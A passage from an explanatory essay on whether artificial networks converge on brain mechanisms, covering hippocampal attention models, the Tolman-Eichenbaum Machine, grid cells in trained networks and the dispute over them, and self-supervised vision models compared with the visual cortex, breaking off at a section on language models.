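### Brief synaptic changes and the hippocampus

*Short-term Hebbian learning can implement transformer-like attention* (Ellwood, 2024) describes how neurons could compare keys and queries, both represented as trains of electrical pulses, by their timing. When the pulses arriving along an axon coincide with the firing of the neuron that receives them, the synapse between them becomes much stronger for a short time, and the axon can briefly control that neuron. The matching happens inside individual dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions where many synapses sit, which allows hundreds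 of comparisons per query. Because the changes fade quickly, the mechanism suits attention over recent input better than Kanerva's lasting counters do. The mechanism is theoretical, and a match between pulse trains is not in itself evidence that a brain area uses such matches for retrieval.

Gershman, Fiete and Irie work at a much larger scale in *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025), suggesting that the hippocampus holds the keys and the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, holds the values. As *Time-Local Transformer* summarises it, keys should be easy to tell apart, whereas values should preserve the content faithfully. No single set of representations is ideal for both, which would give the brain a reason to separate them.

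This account has the best empirical support of the four, but the evidence comes from behaviour. For instance, people can recognise an item as familiar without recalling anything about it, which makes sense if a cue can match a key without retrieving the value. Other theories of memory also explain familiarity, and Gershman, Fiete and Irie call the connections speculative. They make a more specific prediction about how people sometimes exaggerate the differences between similar things they remember. If memory has separate keys and values, this distortion should be reversible, but nobody has tested that yet.

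### Telling the proposals apart

König and Negrello suggest that the cortical column, a small vertical block of cortex, could also compute attention. In their scheme, feedback from higher areas supplies the queries, sideways connections from neighbouring columns supply the keys, and incoming sensory signals supply the values. Inhibitory neurons roughly approximate the division. König and Negrello offer this as a hypothesis, and mention another proposal that spreads attention heads across loops between the cortex and the thalamus. Theorists have now argued that attention could be computed in the cerebellum, the hippocampus, the cortex and almost any region with astrocytes. They can't all be right about where the brain performs attention, so an anatomical resemblance is weak evidence until someone tests it by interfering with the circuit.

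Kozachkov and colleagues suggest training an animal and a transformer on the same memory task, then silencing astrocytes in the animal's hippocampus. If the animal's brain activity still resembled the transformer's just as closely, that would count against their hypothesis. Researchers can't yet switch astrocytes off selectively and reversibly enough to do this. König and Negrello propose a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning. They predict that disrupting feedback would stop a subject from adopting the new rule, while disrupting the sideways connections would leave the subject knowing the rule but unable to match the cards.

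## Place cells and grid cells in trained networks

The proposals about where the brain might compute attention mostly match a circuit to a formula, and few recordings are available to test them. Brains and trained networks can be compared more directly on navigation, because some neurons in and around the hippocampus fire in such distinctive patterns that researchers can look for the same patterns in a network's units.

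A place cell, found in the hippocampus, fires when the animal is at a particular location. A grid cell, found in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fires at many locations, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. (Many papers call the lattice hexagonal, because each point has six nearest neighbours.) Grid cells are grouped into modules, and the lattices within a module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. A rodent has a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one to the next. In a new environment, place cells "remap", which means that each one fires at a new and apparently random location, whereas two grid cells in the same module that fired at neighbouring locations still fire at neighbouring locations.

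Path integration means keeping track of your position by adding up your own movements. Someone who walks three metres north and four metres east in the dark can work out that the starting point is five metres away. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, explain why grid cells suit this task. Place cells would make it easy to update a position, but every location would need its own cell, whereas modules of grid cells need far fewer. For example, a corridor with twelve positions can be covered by one module of three cells that take turns to fire and another module of four. These seven cells give every position its own combination, and a step forward moves each module on by one cell wherever the animal is. Experiments also link grid cells to path integration. When researchers removed a type of glutamate receptor from the brain region that contains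 grid cells in mice, grid cells stopped working properly, other spatial cells did not, and the mice got worse at path integration.

### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

*The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020) introduced TEM, a model of the hippocampus that resembles a transformer. TEM learns to predict what it will see next as it moves around simulated environments. Suppose it starts at a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig. If it now goes west, it should predict the cat, although it has never gone west from the pig. To do this, it has to have learned that going north, east, south and west leads back to the starting point; memorising sequences isn't enough. Each environment has its own random arrangement of objects, so only the rule about space carries over to the next one.

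TEM keeps its sense of location apart from what it sees, and joins the two in memory:

1. It updates a location code g with every action: new g = σ(gWₐ). Here σ is a simple function applied to each number, and Wₐ is a matrix for the action a, so north has one matrix and east another.
2. It multiplies every element of g by every element of the sensory input x. The list of products, p, records what was where.
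3. It stores p by Hebbian learning, adding pᵀp to a memory matrix M.
4. To make a prediction, it computes the location code for the next position, uses this as a cue to retrieve a stored p, and extracts the sensory part.

The memory M changes at every step and starts afresh in each environment. The action matrices change slowly, through backpropagation, and are the same in all environments, so they can hold only what the environments have in common. The same design also handles non-spatial relationships. In a family tree, for example, the matrix for "uncle" must change the code in the same way as the matrix for "father" followed by the matrix for "brother".

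Whittington and colleagues assign g to the medial entorhinal cortex, x to the lateral entorhinal cortex and p to the hippocampus. After training, many units in g resembled grid cells or band cells, which fire in parallel stripes, and units in p resembled place cells. When the simulated animal tended to stay near walls or approach objects, g also developed units like the border cells and object-vector cells found in rodents.

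TEM also predicted that hippocampal remapping is not random, contrary to the usual view. A hippocampal unit in TEM needs input from particular entorhinal units, so when it remaps, it should move to another location where the same grid cells fire. Whittington and colleagues tested this in existing recordings by measuring each grid cell's firing rate at the spot where a place cell fired most, and comparing the rates across two environments. The correlation was 0.32 for 115 pairs of cells in rats and 0.27 for 64 pairs in mice, both higher than expected by chance. For TEM's own units it was 0.31. The correlations are modest, but the prediction was specific and new, so TEM is better supported than most models of the hippocampus.

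Neuroscientists designed TEM around the anatomy of the hippocampus, so it is not itself a case of convergence. Dorrell and Whittington point out that its designers built in the modular structure, so some of its resemblance to the brain was there from the start.

### From memory retrieval to attention

The algebra that links TEM to a transformer is short. TEM's memory is a Hopfield network. In their 2021 paper, Whittington and colleagues consider a single update and leave out the function σ. For a cue q, the memory then returns

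qM = Σ (q·pₘ) pₘ

where the sum runs over the stored memories. Each memory counts in proportion to its dot product with the cue, which is attention without the softmax.

The cue contains only a location, so the dot product simplifies. Because p consists of products of location and sensory elements, q·pₘ equals g·gₘ, the match between the current and the stored location codes, multiplied by the sum of the elements of xₘ. Extracting the sensory part multiplies each term by the sum of the elements of gₘ as well. If these sums are the same for every memory, they amount to a constant α, and the prediction is

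retrieved x = α Σ (g·gₘ) xₘ

A transformer that used location codes as queries and keys, and sensory inputs as values, would compute softmax(gGᵀ/√d)X, where the rows of G and X are the stored codes and inputs. Whittington and colleagues expect training to make the sums constant, though they don't prove it, because TEM would otherwise favour some memories over others for no good reason.

For example, suppose the location code in the walk from the cat to the pig has four elements, which mark the south, north, west and east sides of the square. After the final step west, the current code is (1, 0, 1, 0).

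| Stored observation | Stored location code | Match with current code | Share of the result without softmax | Share with softmax, matches multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 50% | 90.7% |
| Dog | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 25% | 4.5% |
| Frog | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Pig | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 25% | 4.5% |

Both versions predict the cat, but the softmax version does it much more cleanly. In this scheme, the location code serves the same purpose as a transformer's position encodings.

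### The modified transformer

To turn this into a working model, Whittington and colleagues made three changes to the standard transformer:

1. The queries and keys depend only on the position codes, through the same matrix, and the values depend only on the sensory input. Ordinarily all three depend on both.
2. Each step can attend only to earlier steps, since the animal can't remember places it has yet to visit.
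3. The network computes each position code from the previous one and the latest action, with learned matrices. Standard position codes are fixed mixtures of sines and cosines that count along the sequence.

The changes are similar to existing engineering practice. Many language models already attend only to earlier words. Engineers had found that transformers work best when position codes affect the queries and keys but not the values, and a few had tried computing position codes recurrently. However, the equation for the new position codes, e ← σ(eWₐ), is the same as TEM's equation for the location code except for the letter used.

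This is important because the grid-like units appeared in the position codes, the part of the model that matches TEM by design and that a standard transformer lacks. The place-like units came from the attention mechanism, in a version with separate feature and memory neurons. They are closer to something engineers had already built, but they are also less surprising, because a memory neuron responds when the current location code is similar to the one it stores, so it was bound to fire around a particular place.

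These memory neurons remap at random between environments, which conflicts with the 2020 finding that real place cells do not remap at random. Whittington and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may also contain the feature neurons, which keep their relationship to grid cells. A recording from a mixture of both types would then show the partial regularity seen in animals. This explanation could be right, but they devised it to fit a result they already knew.

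The transformer version has a more useful consequence for neuroscience, because it fits hippocampal indexing theory. According to this theory, the hippocampus stores an index to a memory rather than its content. The index binds together patterns of activity in different parts of the cortex, so that reviving one pattern can bring back the rest. A memory neuron connected to several cortical areas does this. The transformer version also needs fewer cells. To combine 100 location elements with 50 sensory elements, TEM needs 5,000 hippocampal units, one for each product, and adding a third area with 40 elements raises this to 200,000. The transformer version needs 190 feature neurons for the three areas, plus one memory neuron for each memory.

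The transformer version also learned much faster. Whittington and colleagues stopped training it after 20,000 updates, while the original TEM could need up to 50,000. They caution that they can't call this a fair comparison, because they had not optimised the original code for speed. They claim that a transformer of this kind is mathematically close to certain models of the hippocampus, but they do not infer from the shared place and grid cells that transformers are closely related to the brain.

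Summarizing the work as "transformers reproduce place and grid cells" leaves out both the modifications and this caveat. Two of the three researchers had helped to create TEM, so they knew which changes would bring the transformer closer to it. Engineers arrived at the attention formula without neuroscience, and Ramsauer and colleagues had already shown its resemblance to associative memory. But the component that produces grid cells came from a model of the brain. The work is therefore fairly weak evidence that engineers would have arrived at the hippocampus's solution unaided, and better evidence that the two fields can improve each other's models.

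### Grid cells in networks that track position

It would be more impressive if grid cells appeared in an ordinary network trained only to path-integrate, and several groups reported something like this. In 2018 Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks to work out position from velocity, and found units with grid-like and band-like responses, though the grids were often square. That year, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind also reported grid-like units in a larger network that learned to navigate. Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering grid cells, was struck that the model reached the pattern while "coming from a totally different perspective", according to The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain*.

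The groups that studied grid cells in trained networks drew partly on neuroscience. Banino and colleagues trained their network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, so its training target came from neuroscience. All of the groups also knew what grid cells look like and hoped to find them.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, proposed a mathematical explanation of when trained networks develop grids. They also argued that the hexagonal patterns in Banino's network were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Their own networks produced much clearer grids, and they concluded that grids arise generically in networks that path-integrate under biologically plausible constraints.

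### The objection that researchers built the grids in

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how general the result was. They trained more than 11,000 networks on simulated walks around an arena 2.2 metres square, varying the type of network, the training procedure and the format of the position output. They counted a network as having grids if just one unit had a high enough grid score. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few had even one grid-like unit.

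The form of the output mattered most. Networks that output coordinates, or distance and angle, did not develop grids, and neither did networks whose output units each responded in a smooth bump around a preferred location, like idealised place cells. Grids appeared when each bump had a trough around it, but reliably only with one formula for this shape. Real place cells have no such trough. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that several papers described one formula, a difference of two bell curves of equal height, while the accompanying code used another. The formula in the papers produced no grids. When the researchers searched the most promising range of related shapes, one run out of 1,086 did as well as the formula in the code, and two more runs with the same settings but different random starting weights failed.

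The theory that Sorscher and colleagues had developed explains why the shape matters. A network that has to reconstruct its targets with limited means will favour waves of whatever wavelength is strongest in them. In one dimension, a bump with a trough around it contains a wave with frequency k in the amount

α₁σ₁ exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − α₂σ₂ exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

where α₁ and σ₁ are the height and width of the bump, α₂ and σ₂ are those of the wider curve subtracted from it, and k is 2π divided by the wavelength. Without the trough, the amount is greatest at k = 0, which is a uniform response with no pattern. Now take a bump 12 centimetres wide and subtract a curve twice as wide and half as high. The two cancel at k = 0, and the strongest wave has a wavelength of about 78 centimetres. Waves of this length in three directions, 60 degrees apart, add up to a triangular lattice. If researchers double both widths,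 the wavelength doubles too.

The spacing of the networks' grids increased with the width of the target bumps, so by choosing the width, the researchers had in effect chosen the spacing. Each network developed only one grid module, whereas a brain has several. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the output units several fields of different sizes, as real place cells have, the networks tracked position just as well but had no grids. Sorscher and colleagues had themselves reported that networks with no velocity input can develop grids from the same kind of target, so path integration evidently did not produce the lattice.

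This also affects how much weight to give the encoding score. One set of these networks predicted recordings from the entorhinal cortex of mice nearly as well as other mice did, despite having few grid cells and only one spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the regression gives higher scores to networks with more varied activity. They measured variety with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one independent direction of the network's activity. If four directions vary equally, the ratio is 4, and if one dominates, it is close to 1. Networks with higher ratios had higher encoding scores. This correlation comes from a small number of designs, and Schaeffer and colleagues warn against relying on it, but other groups have since found the same pattern in monkey vision and human hearing.

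### The reply and the counter-reply

Sorscher and colleagues published a response, which their critics Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues describe in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). By this account, Sorscher and colleagues complained that the 2022 paper had implied hidden fine-tuning, and argued that the 2019 theory already covered its results. They also argued that the networks are robust, saying that grids survive changes in the width of the bumps and that even bumps without a trough can produce grids under the right settings. They provided new code with the last claim.

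Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the new code uses a more elaborate network, similar to Banino's, and gives square lattices. Lowering the dropout rate, the learning rate or another incidental setting removes these lattices, although the network still tracks position. They point out that the response tested robustness only for widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, while their own tests covered 8 to 20. They also dispute the theory's claim that a ban on negative firing rates should favour triangular lattices over square ones, because in their tests the ban increased both.

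The two sides disagree more about how to describe the mathematics than about the mathematics itself. Both accept that the target must contain a preferred wavelength. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues continued to emphasize path integration in their 2023 paper, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. Its first highlight is that networks "trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells". The critics are right that this description leaves out how much the result depends on the target.

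The result from 11,000 networks is less decisive than it looks because it gives the share of tested settings that worked, not the probability that evolution would find grid cells. A brain could have the settings that work. The unrealistic targets are a more serious problem. A further paper, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), questioned the theory's assumptions about place cells and concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

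Khona concluded in the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) that deep learning models will tell us about the brain, but "only after you inject a lot of biological knowledge into the ...". This bears directly on the five-step argument.

### Where the 2026 review leaves the dispute

Dorrell and Whittington reviewed twenty years of theories about why grid cells exist, and members of both camps read their drafts. They agree with the critics that the trough around each bump is essential to Sorscher's networks and that nobody has seen it in real place cells. But they say the critics leave out how path integration aligns the lattices. Networks that only have to represent position, with the same kind of target, still develop triangular lattices because of that target, but the orientations fall into two groups 30 degrees apart. Adding path integration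 lines the lattices up, as in a real module, so the cells work as a set.

They then ask which code for position is best under different requirements, assuming that firing rates can't be negative and that neurons are scarce. A code scores well on a "linear" measure of quality if a simple weighted sum of firing rates gives the position. On a "nonlinear" measure, a code can also score well if only a combination of cells identifies the position.

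| Must the code support path integration? | Linear measure of quality | Nonlinear measure of quality |
|---|---|---|
| No | Place cells | Cells with several scattered fields |
| Yes | One module of grid cells | Several modules of grid cells |

Only one combination of requirements produces the arrangement seen in the brain. Dorrell and Whittington know of just two models that produce it without built-in modules. One is their own, and the other is by Schaeffer, Fiete and colleagues, who used a measure that Dorrell's group had proposed. The leading critics have therefore also produced grid cells by training a network, and the remaining disagreement is about which requirements are needed.

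This is reasonable support for premise 3, that hard problems have few good solutions, since a short list of general requirements seems to lead to a very particular code. But the theorists worked backwards from grid cells to get the list. The table's results also depend on neurons being scarce. When there are more neurons than positions to tell apart, place cells are best in all four cases, so an engineer with plenty of units would have no reason to end up with grid cells.

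Even a network that has the same kinds of cells as the brain may use them in a different algorithm. In the entorhinal cortex, some cells fire at the points of a lattice only when the animal is heading in a certain direction. The leading mechanistic theory is that these cells shift activity from each grid cell to the one whose lattice lies a step further in that direction, and measurements of the connections in living animals fit this well. Two groups found that standard recurrent networks instead track position mostly with band-like units, and can do so without their grid cells. The grid cells in these networks seem to result from the choice of training target.

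### Grid cells from predicting the senses

A recent model avoids the dispute over targets by having no spatial target. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a network of 2,048 units only to predict its next sensory input from a noisy, incomplete version of the current one and signals about its own movement. The network developed 307 place-like and 58 grid-like units. In *REMI*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2025) had still trained their grid cells on simulated grid-cell activity, on the grounds that no existing model produced place and grid cells together. TEM had already produced both kinds from sensory prediction, but its designers had separated the location code from the memory in advance, whereas in the 2026 network the roles emerged during training.

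During training, place-like units appeared before grid-like ones, which is also the order in young rats. When the simulated animal ran through a maze of narrow corridors, the grids fragmented, as they do in real animals. However, the network has only one module, and its grid-like units were much less consistent across training runs than its place-like units. In ten runs with different starting weights, the number of grid-like units averaged 30 with a standard deviation of 19, while the number of place-like units averaged 299 with a standard deviation of 5.

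The grids also depended on a biological constraint called Dale's law, under which all of a neuron's outgoing connections are excitatory or all are inhibitory. When Wang and colleagues removed it, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3, though this somewhat overstates the effect because 58 was an unusually good run. When they kept Dale's law but let the network learn the constant that each unit adds to its input, as engineers normally do, place-like units survived but no grid-like units did. Next-input prediction is a very common goal in machine learning, so engineers could well have come across place cells this way by accident. To get grid cells, they would also have had to impose Dale's law and keep the network from learning those constants, which they usually have no reason to do.

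## Self-supervised vision models and the visual cortex

Networks that learn from photographs almost always develop edge detectors, whereas grid cells emerge in networks only under special conditions. Edge detectors are also the oldest case of a network's units coming to resemble neurons. The simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in V1 are edge detectors of the same kind. They respond best to a pattern roughly like a Gabor wavelet, which is a short run of light and dark stripes that fades out on all sides.

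In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that such filters follow from a simple goal, sparse coding, which is to describe an image accurately while keeping few units active. Yamins (2025), in *Unsupervised Models of the Visual System*, a Stanford lecture, gives the loss as

L = |x − O(H(x))|² + λ|H(x)|

Here x is the image, H(x) is the activity of the hidden units, and O(H(x)) is the image that the network rebuilds from that activity. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises total activity. With λ = 0.1, a description with an error of 0.5 and a total activity of 3 has a loss of 0.8. This is lower than the loss of 1.2 for a more accurate description with an error of 0.2 and a total activity of 10. Photographs are full of edges, and one edge detector can replace many units that each describe a single pixel.

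AlexNet is a better example of engineers converging on the brain than Olshausen and Field's model, which doesn't count because it started from a theory about what neurons are for. Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, in 2012 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and the filters in its first layer also came to look like Gabor wavelets. Its small local windows go back to Hubel and Wiesel, but the filters inside them began as random numbers. Olshausen and Field's model learned to rebuild images, which is quite a different goal from naming what is in them, so the edges in both sets of filters probably come from the photographs. That fits premise 3, that hard problems have few good solutions, but only for the first and simplest stage of vision.

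### Better recognition, better prediction

The inferior temporal cortex (IT), near the end of the object-recognition pathway, is a harder test. Yamins, Hong, Cadieu and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, compared many layered networks and found that those better at categorising objects were also better at predicting the responses of IT neurons. A network trained only to classify objects predicted these responses better than one trained directly on the neural data. Later work, summarised in *STSBench*, found that early layers best predict V1 and later layers best predict V4 (an intermediate area) and IT.

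For a while this suggested that engineers could explain the visual cortex as a by-product of improving image recognition. The weakness was that the models were trained on labels, a method Yamins calls an "effective proxy, but just obviously deeply wrong". AlexNet learned from over a million photographs, each labeled with its category, and the categories included 90 breeds of dog. Monkeys don't receive such labels, and human infants start to receive labels only when they begin to understand language, as *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* points out.

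### Training without labels

Self-supervised methods take their targets from the images themselves. *Contrastive* training makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it differently and shifting its colours. The network turns every copy into a list of numbers, and training pulls the two lists from one photograph together while pushing them away from the lists for other photographs. SimCLR, which Google researchers published in 2020, uses the loss

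L = −ln [ exp(s/τ) / (exp(s/τ) + Σ exp(sₖ/τ)) ]

where s is the similarity between the two copies, the sₖ are similarities to other images, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. (The fraction is the same softmax that attention uses.) Suppose τ is 0.5 and the similarities to two other images are 0.1 and −0.2. If the two copies have a similarity of 0.3, the loss is 0.71. Raising that similarity to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.27. To get there, the network has to ignore what cropping and recolouring change and keep what identifies the scene. Photographs of two dogs tend to end up close together because they share many of those features, although nobody has told the network what a dog is.

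*Self-distillation* drops the comparison with other images. A "student" network receives one altered copy of an image, a "teacher" network receives another, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's past weights. The two networks could match by producing the same output for every image, so engineers add steps to prevent this. According to Yamins, engineers dropped the comparison images for implementation and hardware reasons, which is good evidence that this change did not come from neuroscience.

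Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream*, found that contrastive networks predicted the responses of neurons in several areas of the primate visual cortex at least as well as the best label-trained networks. They also trained networks on video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads for about two hours a week. The contrastive network predicted neural responses substantially better than PredNet, even though PredNet's design follows a theory of the brain, predictive coding, and the contrastive network's does not. However, PredNet is only one version of that theory.

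Networks trained on the infant video remain poor at recognising objects, and Yamins leaves open whether the cause is the algorithms or the amount of data. The mistakes of label-free networks were also less human-like until Zhuang and colleagues added about 3 per cent of the usual number of labels.

Harvard psychologists Konkle and Alvarez reached similar conclusions with human brain scans in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (2022). They trained a contrastive version of AlexNet and a label-trained one on the same photographs. The contrastive network named 37 per cent of objects correctly and the label-trained network 59 per cent, yet the label-trained network matched the brain significantly better in only 4 of 60 comparisons. Neither network matched the brain closely when people looked at 72 everyday objects. In the furthest forward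 part of the visual pathway studied, the contrastive network accounted for 32 per cent of the explainable variation and the label-trained one for 28. Konkle and Alvarez suspect that the networks capture texture well but miss overall shape.

Some contrastive networks also develop units that respond mainly to faces, bodies, scenes or words, as patches of the human visual cortex do. When Prince, Alvarez and Konkle switched off the units for one category, the network could no longer recognise that category but could still recognise the others. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* (Janini and Cichy, 2026) reports that face and scene units reproduced most of a long list of known preferences of the matching brain areas, such as a preference for curved shapes. This is more specific evidence of similarity to the brain than a high encoding score,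 because a network could easily have had face units with the wrong preferences.

### The DINOv3 study

Most of these comparisons use networks that differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to say what makes one more brain-like than another. Raugel and colleagues instead trained eight versions of DINOv3, a self-distilling vision transformer, and varied one factor at a time:

| Version | Parameters | Training images |
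|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7 billion | 1.7 billion human-centred photographs |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | The same |
| Large | 300 million | The same |
| Base | 86 million | The same |
| Small | 21 million | The same |
| Human | 300 million | 10 million human-centred photographs |
| Satellite | 300 million | 10 million satellite images |
| Cellular | 300 million | 10 million microscope images of cells |

The human-centred photographs came from sources such as public Instagram posts and street views. Besides the functional MRI scans, the researchers used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. MEG locates activity less precisely than MRI but tracks its timing to within a fraction of a second. Four people viewed 22,500 images in the MEG scanner.

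The 7B version's average encoding score rose from about 0.03 to 0.09, with most of the rise early in training. It reached half of its final value after about 2 per cent of training, or some 800 million images.

During training, the network matched early visual areas such as V1 and V2 first and parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, last. Across regions, the time to reach half of the final score had a correlation of 0.91 with distance from V1. After training, the order of the network's layers also followed the order of processing in the brain. Early layers best predicted the earliest MEG responses and late layers the latest, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation between a region's distance from V1 and the layer that best predicted it was much weaker, at 0.38. Both layer correlations were negative before training, so the network learned this order and didn't simply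 inherit it from having layers.

The final average rose slightly with size, from 0.096 for Small to 0.107 for Giant, which has about fifty times as many parameters. But all four smaller versions scored higher than the 7B version, which averaged 0.09. Either the averages cover different voxels or increasing size eventually stops helping. A separate comparison in *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) points towards the second explanation, since the 7B version explained 12 per cent of the variation in the ventral visual cortex and Base explained 13.

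The type of image mattered too. All three specialised versions became more brain-like with training, but the one trained on human-centred photographs ended up the most brain-like, even in V1. Konkle and Alvarez had found that the choice of training images made very little difference, unless the network saw only faces. The two results are compatible because Konkle and Alvarez's training sets all consisted of ordinary photographs of objects, places and people. A network seems to need images of roughly the kind of scene that people see, but not any particular selection of them.

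### How much the scores establish

The average correlation of 0.09 corresponds to less than 1 per cent of the variation in a voxel's response, and the best voxel's correlation of 0.45 corresponds to about 20 per cent. Neither figure is corrected for noise, and the average includes regions that have little to do with vision. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used the same MRI dataset and corrected for noise. In higher visual areas, the typical model reached about 60 per cent of the best possible score.

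The rise in encoding scores during training is therefore evidence that learning from images, without labels or brain data, moves a network's representations towards the brain's, though no encoding score is evidence of a shared algorithm. Raugel and colleagues also tested only one family of networks, and each voxel pools the activity of a huge number of neurons.

The fitting method may hide some of the effect of training. In *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026), the gap between trained and random networks generally widened when the regression could use only a few units.

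Raugel and colleagues also suggest that the order in which DINOv3 matches brain regions mirrors how children's brains mature. The regions the network matched last tend to expand most between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88) and have the least myelin, the insulation on nerve fibres (−0.85). But these properties change together from the back of the brain to the front, so the correlations amount to one finding.

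Data from infants don't fit the analogy well. The network's match to the brain developed from the bottom of the visual hierarchy upwards, but the infants' cortex didn't mature strictly in that order. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, scanned more than 100 awake two-month-olds and found that high-level areas on the underside of the brain already distinguished categories such as animate and inanimate objects. An area on the side of the brain, which processes objects at an earlier stage, developed categories later.

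### Better vision models that fit the brain less well

If good solutions to vision are rare, the most accurate networks should also be the most brain-like. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that this held only up to a point. On the Brain-Score benchmark, networks' fit to neurons in the monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex improved until they reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, then declined. Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal with other monkey recordings and hundreds of publicly available networks, 111 of which matched human accuracy. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classifies ImageNet photographs more accurately than people do, predicted IT responses no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

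The researchers suspect that the most accurate networks use different parts of an image than people do. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of each picture that helped them recognise the object. The researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The network that matched people best had middling accuracy and had been trained to resist tiny changes designed to fool it. More accurate networks often relied on backgrounds, textures or even watermarks.

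Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested the effect of scale more carefully, by training over 600 networks themselves. They fitted two curves, in which C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations:

fit to neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

fit to behaviour = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

The first curve has a ceiling of 0.48 and comes within 0.05 of it at about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, a small training run by current standards. The second has no ceiling below a perfect score, but it climbs so slowly that reaching 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, far more than anyone has used. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested. Training without labels, using SimCLR or DINO (an ancestor of DINOv3), led to the same plateau.

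Other critics think the scores measure the wrong thing. A 2023 study led by Jenelle Feather, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested which details networks ignore. The researchers started with noise and adjusted it until one layer of a network responded just as it did to a real photograph. If the network discarded the same details as people do, people should have recognised the synthetic image. When the image was matched to a late layer, they often saw only meaningless patterns, and this was true of self-supervised networks as well. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that predicting responses to a large set of photographs doesn't test any hypothesis about how vision works. They wanted modellers to use controlled experiments that vary one property at a time,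 such as shape, and argued that networks do badly on many of these.

### What the two sides measure

Konkle and Alvarez accept part of this. They offer their networks as proof that a system can learn certain representations from images without labels, not as direct models of the brain. The metamer results don't contradict this weaker claim, which is close to the one needed to support premise 3. Linsley and colleagues found that a network fits IT better if its training rewards it for relying on the same parts of a picture as people do. The data on which parts people rely on came from a game rather than brain recordings, so this improvement didn't depend on neuroscience either.

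But there is still a conflict over the trend:

| Study | What varied between networks | Recordings | Fit to the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raugel and colleagues | Training, size and images within one family | Human MRI and MEG | Rose |
| Yu and colleagues | Accuracy of many existing networks | Human MRI | Rose |
| Konkle and Alvarez | Training method, and accuracy from 26 to 73 per cent | Human MRI | Stayed level |
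| Gokce and Schrimpf | Size and data, all trained from scratch | Monkey neurons | Rose, then levelled off |
| Linsley and colleagues | Accuracy of existing networks, up to superhuman | Monkey neurons | Rose, then fell |

The DINOv3 result is easy to reconcile with a plateau, since a network can improve a lot as it becomes competent and very little after that. Raugel and colleagues start from an untrained network, and much of the improvement they report comes in the first few per cent of training.

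The results of Yu and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Linsley and colleagues, since both compared existing networks by their ImageNet accuracy and used regression to predict the brain. Part of the disagreement may be statistical. Yu and colleagues report one correlation across all their networks, which can be positive even if the best few have stopped improving, whereas Linsley and colleagues looked for a turning point among the networks with the highest brain scores. The recordings also differ, and a voxel averages over so many neurons that a network could match it while getting the individual neurons wrong. Every publicly available network that Linsley and colleagues tested, including those that began with self-supervision, had a final round of training on ImageNet labels. That may have made the networks less like the brain, but it can't explain why Gokce and Schrimpf found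 a plateau without labels.

Metamer tests and encoding scores measure different things, so their results don't really contradict each other. A network with a high encoding score can still fail a metamer test by responding identically to images that look nothing alike to a person. Selecting networks for accuracy on photographs does little to prevent this, because such images hardly ever occur in the training or test data.

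## Next-word prediction and the brain's language areas

Language models are self-supervised, like DINOv3, and are usually trained to predict the next word. A trained model's activity predicts brain recordings from people who read or hear the same text. Some neuroscientists conclude that the brain's language areas also work by predicting words. If they are right, engineers who were only trying to build software that continues text found a principle of human comprehension, which would strongly support premise 2. But researchers use "prediction" to mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

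### Three meanings of prediction

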